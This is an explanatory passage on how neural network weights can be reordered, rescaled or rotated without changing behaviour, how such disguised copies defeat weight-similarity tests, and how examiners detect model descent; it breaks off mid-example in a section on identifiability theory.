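# Disguised copies of neural network weights and how to detect them

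## What it means to copy a model and what an examiner can see

A disguised copy of a neural network is a model whose weights came from another model but no longer look like the original's. Disguise is possible because someone can reorder or rescale many of the weights together without changing the network's outputs. Detection means working out, from the weights or the behaviour, whether one model began as a copy of another.

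Copying a model is ordinary, because many developers publish their models for others to download and build on. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing them, and found large family trees of models built on other models. Copying becomes a problem when someone presents such a model as original work. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of detection methods, cite the case of a Stanford student group that plagiarised a model called MiniCPM. In such disputes, the possible original is called the source model and the possible copy is called the suspect model.

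### Weights, layers and the parts of a transformer

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Its architecture is the fixed procedure for combining them with an input, and together they determine what the network computes. The computation runs through a series of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of weights (a matrix) and passes on the result, often after applying a simple non-linear function. The intermediate values inside a layer are its hidden units, or neurons.

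Most large language models are transformers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding matrix holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and this row is the token's vector. The vector enters the residual stream, which runs through the whole model. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. After the last block, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into a score for every token, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

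Every block has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. Three matrices, Q, K and V, turn each token's vector x into a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key, gives a score for how much the first token draws on the second. The softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and the layer averages the value vectors using those shares. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel, and an output matrix, O, maps their joined results back into the residual stream.

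The second part is the feed-forward layer, which treats each token separately. Many current models use a gated version, which Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write as

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux).

Here the gate matrix G and the up matrix U each map x to a longer vector, σ is a simple function applied to every entry of Gx, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the down matrix D maps the product back to the original length. The entries of this product are the hidden units. Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta, has 14,336 of them in each block. Hidden unit 7 uses row 7 of G, row 7 of U and column 7 of D, and swapping it with hidden unit 9,000 in all three matrices doesn't change the output. Reordering hidden units this way is the simplest example of a weight symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves every output the same.

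Before each part of a block, a normalisation step divides the vector by its overall size (older designs also subtract the mean), then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor called the normalisation gain. The gains are few compared with the other weights, but they rescale the input to every matrix that reads from the residual stream, so a test that combines matrices must account for them.

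### Ways one model can descend from another

A derived model is one whose weights began as some or all of another model's weights. The first six rows below describe derived models. The seventh does not, although people often call it copying too.

| Kind of descent | What its maker does | What survives of the source's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Duplicates the file, perhaps under a new name | All of them, number for number |
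| Rearranged copy | Reorders or rescales weights without changing behaviour | All of the learned content, in other positions or at other scales |
| Fine-tune | Trains the copy further | All of them as starting values, since shifted |
| Pruned model | Removes layers or hidden units, often retraining what is left | The part that remains |
| Enlarged model | Adds or duplicates layers or units, then trains further | Most or all, among new or repeated weights |
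| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging | Some contribution from each source, blended |
| Distilled model | Trains a separate model on the source's outputs | None |

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits (8 instead of 32, say). The result is close to an exact copy, since every number is kept in rounded form. Fine-tuning can involve much more training than its name suggests. Llemma, a mathematics model, began as a version of Llama 2 and then trained on another 750 billion tokens, which Zhu and colleagues put at 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. *AWM* (2025), a paper on comparing weight matrices, tests models with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining. It also tests "upcycling", which reuses a trained model's weights to start a bigger one. Merges add a further complication because the suspect often has several source models,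 as *SELF* (2025) points out.

A model can also descend from another only in part, which a yes-or-no verdict on the whole model would miss. Meta reported that it pruned Llama 3.2-3B from Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues worked out from the weights which block of the larger model each block of the smaller one came from. In the first feed-forward layer, the 8,192 remaining hidden units appeared to come from throughout the original 14,336, not from the first 8,192 in the file. The same tests indicated that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares an embedding layer and some attention matrices with Mistral-7B, although the two models have different architectures.

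Some models pass through more than one of these steps. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7% of downloads went to models produced by two or more successive derivations. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four relations between a model and its base: finetune, quantized, merge and adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model). The site can infer which relation applies, but in the documented example the uploader has already named the base model. An uploader who wants to hide the base can leave out its name.

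### Independence, and two questions about copying

Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if their training began from separately drawn random weights. They treat everything else, including the choice and order of the data, as part of the training procedure, so two models trained on exactly the same text are independent if each had its own random start. A fine-tune is not independent of its source, because its training began from the source's finished weights.

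There is evidence that a model's initial weights leave a lasting trace, even though training changes them heavily. Li and colleagues fed random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded which token each model predicted next. With one random seed, a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights most often predicted token 23,062. With another seed, it most often predicted token 20,694, which made up about 10% of predictions at the longest inputs, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. The effect was far fainter in a small Llama-style model, where the top token stayed below 0.1%. They then found that such biases persist through training, enough to tell apart models that differ only in their seed. *SeedPrints*, by Tong et al., likewise reports that seeds can be told apart at initialisation and throughout large-scale pretraining and later adaptation.

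Shao and colleagues define descent a little differently, counting a suspect as derived from a source if it inherits a "substantial portion" of the source's learned parameters. The two definitions agree in most cases, but they can disagree about a model that reuses only the source's embedding matrix. Such a model is not independent under the first definition, but it may not have inherited enough to count as derived under the second.

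The definition of independence differs most from the everyday idea of copying in the case of distillation, where one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). If the student started from its own random weights, none of its numbers came from the teacher, so the two are independent however closely the student reproduces the teacher's abilities. Asking whether a suspect model is a copy can therefore mean asking whether any of its weights came from the source or whether it learned from the source's outputs.

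The answers can point to different sources for the same model. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a set of smaller models distilled from its reasoning model R1. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) note in *TokenPrint* that these models started from published Qwen and Llama models, and that the 7-billion-weight version started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That version descends from Qwen on the first question and from R1 on the second.

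Distillation is not improper in itself. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, a CNN report, describes it as a common method that leading labs use on their own models to make cheaper versions. The same report covers Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese labs trained on more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, obtained through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports a later allegation by a US official that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own K3. Because both allegations concern outputs, even a perfect test for inherited weights could return "independent" in these cases, and that result would neither support nor weaken the allegations. Evidence of distillation has to come from elsewhere.

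### Measuring resemblance

The most common measure of similarity between two lists of weights is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. Doubling every number in one of the vectors doesn't change the result, because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

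Two long vectors of unrelated random numbers almost always score close to 0. But trained weights are not simply random, and a raw score does not show how high the score might be for two unrelated models. A p-value adds this comparison by giving the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two models were independent.

To obtain a p-value, Zhu and colleagues compute a similarity score between two models, then shuffle the order of one model's hidden units many times, say 99, and recompute the score each time. If the models are independent and training treated all hidden units alike, the original order is as arbitrary as the shuffled ones, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. If it ranks highest, the p-value is 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles. When they ran this test on Llama-2-7B using the distance between weights,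 the four fine-tunes in their main comparison all had p-values of 0.01, while four unrelated models had p-values between 0.26 and 0.98.

A p-value of 0.01 means that independent models would produce a result at least this extreme one time in a hundred, not that there is a 1% chance the models are independent. Such results will therefore turn up by chance if enough tests are run. The same researchers trained two models of the OLMo architecture on the same data from separate random starts and ran four tests at each of four points in training. Fifteen of the sixteen p-values were above 0.05 and the lowest was 0.027, about what chance would give. A tiny p-value is evidence of shared ancestry, but it does not show whether the suspect came from the source, the source from the suspect, or both from a third model.

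An examiner picks a threshold and flags every pair of models beyond it. Two rates measure how well this works. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the true-positive rate as the share of valid claims that a test accepts, and the false-positive rate as the share of invalid claims it accepts. If a test flags 45 of 50 derived models and 4 of 200 unrelated ones, its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 2%. A looser threshold tends to raise both rates, so the researchers recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a stated limit on the false-positive rate. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, a search through 1.86 million unrelated models would wrongly flag about 18,600 of them.

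### White-box and black-box access

An examiner with white-box access can read the suspect model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send it queries and look at the replies. Liu and colleagues place grey-box access between the two, where the examiner can see some internal information but not the full weights. Shao and colleagues observe that white-box methods suit models that anyone can download, while black-box methods also work on commercial services and on a stolen model running behind someone's interface. They assume that the examiner has full access to the source model, which is reasonable when the examiner owns it but less so for an outside auditor.

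An examiner with white-box access can directly answer the first question, whether weights came from the source, and can sometimes tell which ones did. When Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, with Llama 2-70B, the p-value was too small for a standard 64-bit number to represent. Comparing Llama 3.1-70B with Llama 2-70B gave a p-value of 0.571. Reading the weights does not settle the second question, but a white-box examiner can also run the model on any input, and so can do everything a black-box examiner can.

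With queries alone, an examiner has to answer both questions from behaviour, which has several causes. Wu and colleagues gave 32 models 250 fixed prompts and compared the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest near its final layer. Their score for a pair of models is the number of tokens the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, averaged over the prompts. Three pairs with identical training data and no shared weights averaged 0.48. Three pairs of an R1 distillation and the model it started from averaged 0.39, and pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22. Three pairs is a small sample, and R1 distillations have been heavily retrained; by comparison, Qwen2.5-32B and its own instruction-tuned version scored 0.81. Still, shared data alone produced more resemblance here than shared weights did, which makes it harder to infer inheritance from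 behaviour.

Behaviour can still narrow the list of candidates. For each of five R1 distillations, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidate models by the same score, and the true starting model came first once and second four times. In two of those four cases, the top-ranked model was the instruction-tuned version of the same base, so it belonged to the right family.

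## Changes to weights that leave behaviour unchanged

Comparing two models' weights number by number detects an exact copy, but it can completely miss a copy whose weights have been reordered or rescaled. A network small enough to work through by hand illustrates the problem.

### A network with three hidden units

The network takes two numbers as input. Each hidden unit multiplies them by its two incoming weights, adds the results and applies the ReLU function, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone. The network then multiplies each unit's value by an output weight and adds up the three products. For the input (1, 1):

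| Unit | Incoming weights | Sum | After ReLU | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | (3, −1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The output is 7. Now put the units in the order third, first, second, with each unit keeping its own incoming and output weights. The output is 0 + 3 + 4, which is still 7, and the two versions agree on every other input too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. But the weights, written out as one list with the output weights last, look quite different:

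Original: 1, 2, 3, −1, −2, 1, 1, 2, −1

Reordered: −2, 1, 1, 2, 3, −1, −1, 1, 2

The dot product of the two lists is −7 and each has a squared length of 26, so their cosine similarity is −7/26, or about −0.27. Their Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) is √66, about 8.1. Two perpendicular lists of this length would have a cosine similarity of 0 and a distance of about 7.2. By both measures, an exact functional copy is therefore less similar to the original than a perpendicular list would be.

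Scaling changes the weights' values. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 gives (10, 20), and dividing its output weight by 10 gives 0.1. For the input (1, 1), the unit's value is now 30 and its contribution is 30 × 0.1 = 3, as before. This works because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. It fails for negative c because ReLU would then zero out the inputs it used to pass and pass the ones it used to zero out. With the units in their original order, this one change lowers the cosine to 0.60 and puts the two lists 20.1 apart. Scaling and reordering together lower the cosine to 0.002. Each unit can have its own positive factor, so infinitely many lists of nine numbers define this same function.

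### Reordering and scaling in a transformer

Both changes carry over to the gated feed-forward layer, D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux). Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying a vector by P reorders its entries. The transpose Pᵀ puts them back, which means that PᵀP is the identity matrix. If G becomes PG, U becomes PU and D becomes DPᵀ, the layer computes

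DPᵀ(σ(PGx) ⊙ PUx) = DPᵀP(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux).

P can move outside the brackets because σ and ⊙ both treat each entry separately.

Llama 2-7B, one of two models used in *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026), has 11,008 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. These can be arranged in 11,008! orders, or about 6.8 × 10^39,712. The model has 32 such layers, and each can have its own order, so the total for the whole model has about 1.27 million digits. There are too many orders to try them all, but the right one isn't necessarily hard to find, because matching algorithms can pair up the units of two models without going through every order.

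Attention heads can also be reordered. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how this works in ordinary multi-head attention, where a head's query, key and value matrices must move together with its part of the output matrix. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) explains that in these models whole groups can be reordered, as can the query heads within a group, but a query head cannot move to another group without its keys and values.

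Zhu and colleagues list a scaling in which U becomes cU and D becomes D/c for any non-zero c. The factor c carries through the entry-by-entry product, and D/c cancels it. Each row of U can also have its own factor, with the inverse applied to the matching column of D. Negative factors are allowed here because U's output does not go through σ. The gate matrix G cannot be rescaled this way in most current models, because σ is usually the smooth SiLU function, z/(1 + e^(−z)), and multiplying its input by a factor does not generally multiply its output by the same factor. For example, SiLU(1) is about 0.73 and SiLU(2) is about 1.76, which is more than twice as much.

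Hidden units also cannot be replaced with mixtures of one another without changing the model's behaviour. Bento and Seabra explain that mixing units before applying σ gives a different result from mixing them afterwards, and that the same is true of the entry-by-entry product. To rotate the hidden units for compression, they had to add a matrix multiplication that the model performs every time it runs, which made the feed-forward block 3.2% to 5.1% slower. An examiner would see this step in the model's code, whereas a permutation changes neither the code nor the shape of any matrix.

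### Rotating the residual stream

The coordinates of the residual stream can be blended, because nothing acts on them individually once the normalisation gains are removed. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, so RᵀR is the identity. Multiplying by R rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and reordering the coordinates is a special case. This literature loosely calls all such changes rotations, as *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) acknowledges.

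Suppose that every vector x in the stream becomes Rx. The rest of the model has to change to match:

- The embedding supplies Re in place of each token's vector e.
- Each matrix A that takes input from the stream (Q, K, V, G, U and the unembedding) becomes ARᵀ, so that ARᵀRx = Ax.
- Each matrix B that adds its result to the stream (O and D) becomes RB.

A block that used to turn x into x + Bz now turns Rx into Rx + RBz, which is R(x + Bz). So the stream stays rotated by R from the embedding to the last block. The unembedding then undoes the rotation, so every token's score is unchanged.

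The remaining step to check is the normalisation between blocks. Most current models use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. That number depends only on the vector's length, which R does not change because the squared length of Rx is xᵀRᵀRx = xᵀx. So normalising Rx gives the same vector as normalising x and then applying R. For example, (3, 4) and its quarter turn (−4, 3) both have a root mean square of √12.5. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the whole rotated network is equivalent to the original.

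Zhang and Goldstein prove the converse, that any linear map commuting with RMS normalisation must be orthogonal. Normalised vectors all have the same length, so the map must preserve that length, and only orthogonal matrices do this in every direction. Rotations still allow a lot of freedom. In Llama 3.1-8B, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates, a rotation has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 free parameters, or nearly 8.4 million.

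All those numbers describe a single rotation for the whole model. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, stresses that the same R must be applied to every matrix connected to the stream, because the blocks all add their results to one running total. Each block can have its own rotation only if the model has extra matrices on the path that carries the stream past the block. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) adds such matrices, and they would be as visible to an examiner as the extra multiplication in GaugeQuant.

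### Gains and mean subtraction

The learned normalisation gains complicate the rotation because each gain multiplies a single coordinate, and the rotation mixes the coordinates. Unless the gains are all equal, rotating and then applying them gives a different result from applying them and then rotating.

The gains can be moved into the matrix applied after them without changing the output. Write γ for the list of gains, diag(γ) for the matrix with those gains on its diagonal, and x̂ for the normalised vector. Applying a matrix A to the scaled vector gives A diag(γ)x̂, which depends on A and γ only through the product A diag(γ). One can therefore multiply the gains into A and set them all to 1. More generally, any non-zero gains γ′ can replace γ if A becomes A diag(γ) diag(1/γ′). For example, if the gains are (2, 0.5) and a row of A is (3, 4), the effective row is (6, 2). Gains of (1, 1) with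 the row (6, 2) give the same result, and so do gains of (10, 0.1) with the row (0.6, 20).

Zhu and colleagues combine this with the rotation, so that a reading matrix becomes A diag(γ)Rᵀ diag(1/γ′). A few thousand gains can alter millions of weights this way. Two simpler changes need no merging. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that the stream's coordinates can be reordered if the gains move with them, and that any coordinate can change sign.

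Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing by their spread. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) says this operation "distinguishes the all-ones direction", meaning that it removes whatever part of the vector points along (1, 1, …, 1). A general rotation moves that direction, so LayerNorm then removes the wrong part. Even flipping the sign of one coordinate breaks the equivalence. For example, subtracting the mean from (1, 2, 3) gives (−1, 0, 1). Flipping the first sign gives (−1, 2, 3), whose mean is 4/3, so subtracting the mean now gives (−7/3, 2/3, 5/3), which no sign flips can turn into (−1, 0, 1). Reordering the coordinates is still harmless, because it doesn't change the mean.

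A model with LayerNorm can be rotated without changing its behaviour in two ways. One is to use only rotations that leave the all-ones direction in place, and *Transformer models are gauge invariant* builds its symmetry group from these. The other is to subtract the mean before the normalisation step. In SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues do this by multiplying the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream by M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, d is the number of coordinates and 1 is the all-ones vector. Every vector in the stream then already has a mean of zero, so RMS normalisation can replace LayerNorm. They merge LayerNorm's gains and learned offsets into the neighbouring layers. Any rotation then leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but because the normalisation step has changed, the converted model nominally has a different architecture from the original.

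### Queries and keys

Inside an attention head, queries and keys matter only through their dot products. For tokens with normalised vectors x and y, the score is (Qx)·(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy, before division by the usual constant. Take any invertible matrix A and let Q become AQ while K becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀK. The new score is

xᵀQᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀKy = xᵀQᵀKy,

the same as before. A does not need to be a rotation. It can stretch and shear the queries as long as the keys undergo the opposite change. With 128 entries in each query, A has 128 × 128 = 16,384 free numbers per head.

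Most current models restrict this freedom with rotary position encoding. The method groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane and turns it through an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane turns at its own speed. If T is the combined turn for the distance between two tokens, the score becomes xᵀQᵀTKy, and T now stands between the two changes that used to cancel:

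xᵀQᵀAᵀT(A⁻¹)ᵀKy.

They cancel only if Aᵀ commutes with T for every distance between tokens. A stretch can fail this condition. Suppose the query and key are both (1, 1), and A doubles the query's first entry, so the key's first entry halves. With no turn, the score is 2 before the change and (2, 1)·(0.5, 1) = 2 after it. If T rotates the key by a quarter turn, the score changes from (1, 1)·(−1, 1) = 0 to (2, 1)·(−1, 0.5) = −1.5.

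Turning a plane by a fixed angle commutes with T, since two turns in the same plane can happen in either order. Scaling both of the plane's entries by the same factor also commutes with T. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, under mild conditions on the weights, these are the only changes to a head's queries and keys that leave behaviour unchanged under rotary encoding. A head with 128 entries has 64 planes with two free numbers each, so 128 in total, compared with 16,384 without rotary encoding. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) finds an exception when some planes turn at the same speed, because those planes can also be mixed with one another.

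Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom again, because all the query heads in a group have to match the same keys. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates that a model using both this and rotary encoding has one free number per layer for each entry per head in each group. A layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups and 128 entries per head therefore has 1,024 free numbers, compared with 524,288 in a layer with neither restriction. Some models also normalise their queries and keys, which leaves only sign flips and an overall scale, according to Zhang and Goldstein. With rotary encoding, the two signs in a plane have to agree, because flipping only one is a reflection, which does not commute with a rotation.

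Zhu and colleagues include a free rotation of queries and keys in their list of output-preserving changes, but the attention formula in their proof omits rotary encoding. Llama models use rotary encoding, so the rotation would alter their outputs. A detection test therefore needs to withstand this change only on models without rotary encoding.

Values are less constrained because the attention shares are plain numbers that multiply whole value vectors. For any invertible B, V can become BV if O becomes OB⁻¹. Tran and colleagues show that this holds with or without rotary encoding, since the encoding is not applied to the values.

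### What happens to similarity scores

Each row of the table below compares a matrix before and after one change. A matrix's size here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions.

| Change | Element-wise cosine | Euclidean distance | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reordering of hidden units | Near 0 if the weights average about zero | About 1.4 times the matrix's size | Unchanged |
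| U times c, D divided by c (c positive) | Unchanged for each matrix alone | Grows without limit as c grows | All multiplied or divided by c |
| Separate factor for each hidden unit | Falls as the factors become more uneven | Can grow without limit | Change unevenly |
| Random rotation of the stream, gains already merged | Near 0 | About 1.4 times the matrix's size | Unchanged |
| Moving uneven gains into a matrix | Usually falls | Depends on the gains | Usually change |
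| Turning the rotary planes by random angles | Near 0 | About 1.4 times the matrix's size | Unchanged |
| General invertible change to queries and keys (no rotary encoding) | Can take almost any value | Can grow without limit | Change, but not those of the product QᵀK |

The figure 1.4 is √2, rounded. The squared distance between two matrices of the same size is 2 × size² × (1 − cosine), so a cosine near 0 puts them about √2 times their size apart. Two unrelated matrices of equal size are typically this far apart too. A random reordering leaves one unit in place on average, however many units the layer has, so in a layer of 11,008 units the cosine is near 0.

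Reordering and rotation leave a matrix's singular values unchanged because neither affects how much the matrix stretches vectors. In the three-unit network, the matrix of incoming weights has singular values of √15 and √5, or about 3.87 and 2.24, whatever the order of the units. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 changes them to about 22.4 and 3.8. Zhang and Goldstein suggest singular values, and norms computed from them, as preliminary indicators that two models are similar. These indicators would miss a copy with new gains or a separate factor for each unit, so none of the three measures stays the same under every change in the table. Better tests either compute combinations in which the change cancels or try to undo the change first.

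Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a full-sized model. One of their tests compares the up matrices of two models. For Llama 2-7B and its fine-tune Vicuna, the p-value was too small to represent as a 64-bit number. They then applied a rotation, new gains and scaling to both models and compared each result with the original Llama 2-7B. The p-value was 0.688 for the transformed Vicuna and 0.517 for the transformed Llama 2. For the first-generation Llama, which is independent of Llama 2, it was 0.595. The missing rotary step does not weaken this result, because the test does not use queries or keys.

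### What rounding does to exact equality

The equations above hold for real numbers, but computers round their results, so even the order of a sum can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

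Rounding affects each symmetry to a different degree. Reordering hidden units keeps every stored weight the same and changes only the order in which the layer adds its terms. Scaling by a power of two is exact in binary arithmetic unless a number leaves the format's range. Other scale factors and general rotations produce weights that need rounding before storage, in addition to the rounding that happens whenever the model runs. This is why Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), whose compression method *QuaRot* rotates a model's weights, say that the output stays the same "assuming sufficient precision".

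The effect is small in ordinary 16-bit formats. Bento and Seabra compared models with and without their rotations on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity was unchanged at 4.08 for Llama 2-7B and 9.56 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, although the test text was only 2,048 tokens long. Generated text can still differ, because when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can decide between them, and the two models' replies may diverge from that point. An examiner therefore cannot require a disguised copy to match the source word for word.

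Two models that behave identically can differ greatly after quantisation, which rounds their weights coarsely. When Bento and Seabra stored the weights of those same two versions of Llama 2-7B in 4 bits, perplexity rose to 13.22 in the version without the rotations but only to 5.45 in the version with them.

### Ordinary uses of the same symmetries

Many engineers rotate models because of that difference. Transformers often have a few coordinates with very large values, and a 4-bit format must stretch its few levels to cover them, leaving little resolution for the other values. A rotation spreads the large values over many coordinates. With QuaRot, Ashkboos and colleagues stored Llama 2-70B in 4 bits while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples, and perplexity rose by at most 0.47. Rotary encoding limited them too. They could not merge their rotation into the query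 and key matrices, so they had to apply it each time the model ran.

SliceGPT makes a model smaller by rotating the stream so that its first coordinates carry most of the variation, then deleting the last ones. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2-70B in this way and kept 99% of its performance on the same kind of task, compared with 90% for the much smaller Phi-2. The deletion changes the model's function, although the rotation before it does not. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses rotations to align two models before merging them. Published compressed models may have rotated weights for reasons like these, so a rotation is not in itself a sign that anyone meant to hide where a model came from.

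Reordering has a use in computer security. Attackers can hide malicious software in the weights of a model that they publish for download, and a program that extracts it has to find the right weights in the right places. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, propose that whoever downloads a model should shuffle its hidden units and attention heads, which scrambles the hidden data without changing what the model computes. They measured the cost on four image classifiers and one language model:

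| Model | Share of weights moved | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 76% | 74.434% | 74.434% |
| ResNet50 | 80% | 80.844% | 80.844% |
| ResNet101 | 88% | 81.904% | 81.904% |
| VGG11 | 100% | 69.046% | 69.044% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | About 60% | 18.09 | 18.01 ± 0.2 |

The image scores are accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, where VGG11's loss of 0.002 percentage points amounts to one picture in 50,000. The language score is F1, which measures overlap with the correct answers on a question-answering test, averaged over ten runs. Gilkarov and Dubin attribute the small differences to floating-point rounding and to graphics processors that do not always repeat a calculation identically. The Llama result is weaker evidence because the model started at only 18 out of 100, so its score could not fall far, but the drop is well within the variation between runs. Changes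 that are not symmetries reduced accuracy far more. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to ResNet50's weights cut its accuracy to 48.8%, and deleting 1% of its weights cut it to 55.4%.

The shuffling also worked against MaleficNet, a method of hiding malware that uses error correction and was designed to survive noise, fine-tuning and pruning. Extraction fails once the signal-to-noise ratio falls below 1. For one piece of malware hidden in Llama-3.2-1B, the full shuffle lowered the ratio from 7.5 to −1.7, and the ratio was also negative for every other combination of malware and model in that comparison. On the image models, shuffling less than about 40% of the weights did not prevent extraction. An ownership mark that depends on the positions of particular weights is also vulnerable to shuffling, which is why some watermarks rely on quantities that reordering does not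 change.

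## Whether a model's behaviour determines its weights

An examiner who can undo reordering, scaling and rotation can detect any copy disguised only by those changes. Whether other exact disguises exist depends on how far a network's function determines its weights, a problem called identifiability. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with posing the problem for neural networks in 1990. For simple kinds of network, the function often determines the weights up to the ordinary symmetries. But these theorems hold only under certain conditions, and none yet covers a complete transformer.

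### Theorems for tanh and ReLU networks

The earliest results concern networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Each hidden unit also adds a bias, a learned constant, to its weighted sum. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), changing the sign of a unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that reordering units and changing signs in this way are the only exact disguises for a network with one hidden layer, provided that the network is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Networks that aren't minimal can have other disguises. For example, if two units have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their output weights matters, so output weights of 2 and 3 could become 1 and 4.

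Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended this to any number of layers. They require that no weight or bias is zero, that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and that the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit is not a fraction with a small denominator. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range meet these conditions with probability 1. The outputs of such a network on all possible inputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight and bias, up to order and sign.

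The proof lets the input t take complex values. A first-layer unit with weight w and bias b computes tanh((wt + b)/2), which becomes infinite at evenly spaced points 2π/|w| apart. The spacing of these points gives the size of the weight, and their position gives the bias. In the next layer, infinitely many such points crowd around each point from the layer before, so counting the levels of crowding gives the number of layers.

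A ReLU unit puts a crease in the network's output, a change of slope, wherever the unit's weighted sum passes through zero. For a first-layer unit with two inputs, the crease is a straight line. A later unit's crease bends where it crosses an earlier unit's crease, so the bends can be used to work out which layer each unit belongs to. Phuong and Lampert used this to study architectures with one output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and positive scaling of the units.

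This result proves only that at least one such network exists for each architecture, so a trained network might not be one of them. It also compares that network only with "general" networks of the same architecture, a class that includes almost all weight settings but excludes those with accidental cancellations.

Later work removed some of these limits. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) covers architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input, and shows that randomly chosen weights have a positive probability of being identifiable. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) requires only that the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, and it compares a weight setting against all others, including degenerate ones. It also shows that the functions of such an architecture vary in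 as many dimensions as it has weights and biases, minus one for each hidden unit. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and biases, but its functions vary in only 10 dimensions because each hidden unit has a scale factor that can change without changing the function.

### Hidden symmetries

Some ReLU networks allow changes beyond reordering and scaling, which Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. The simplest case is a unit that is never active. Suppose a second-layer unit receives the values a and b from two first-layer units, with weights −1 and −2 and a bias of −1. ReLU outputs are never negative, so −a − 2b − 1 is never above −1 and the unit always outputs zero. Its output weight could be any number, and its incoming weights any other negative numbers, without changing the network's output. Someone disguising a copy could overwrite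 all of these weights, but the weights of the units that do affect the output would stay the same.

A single weight between two units in neighbouring layers also has no effect if the units are never active on the same input.

Hidden symmetries can occur even when every unit is needed. Take two units that receive a and b, again never negative, and whose outputs the network simply adds together:

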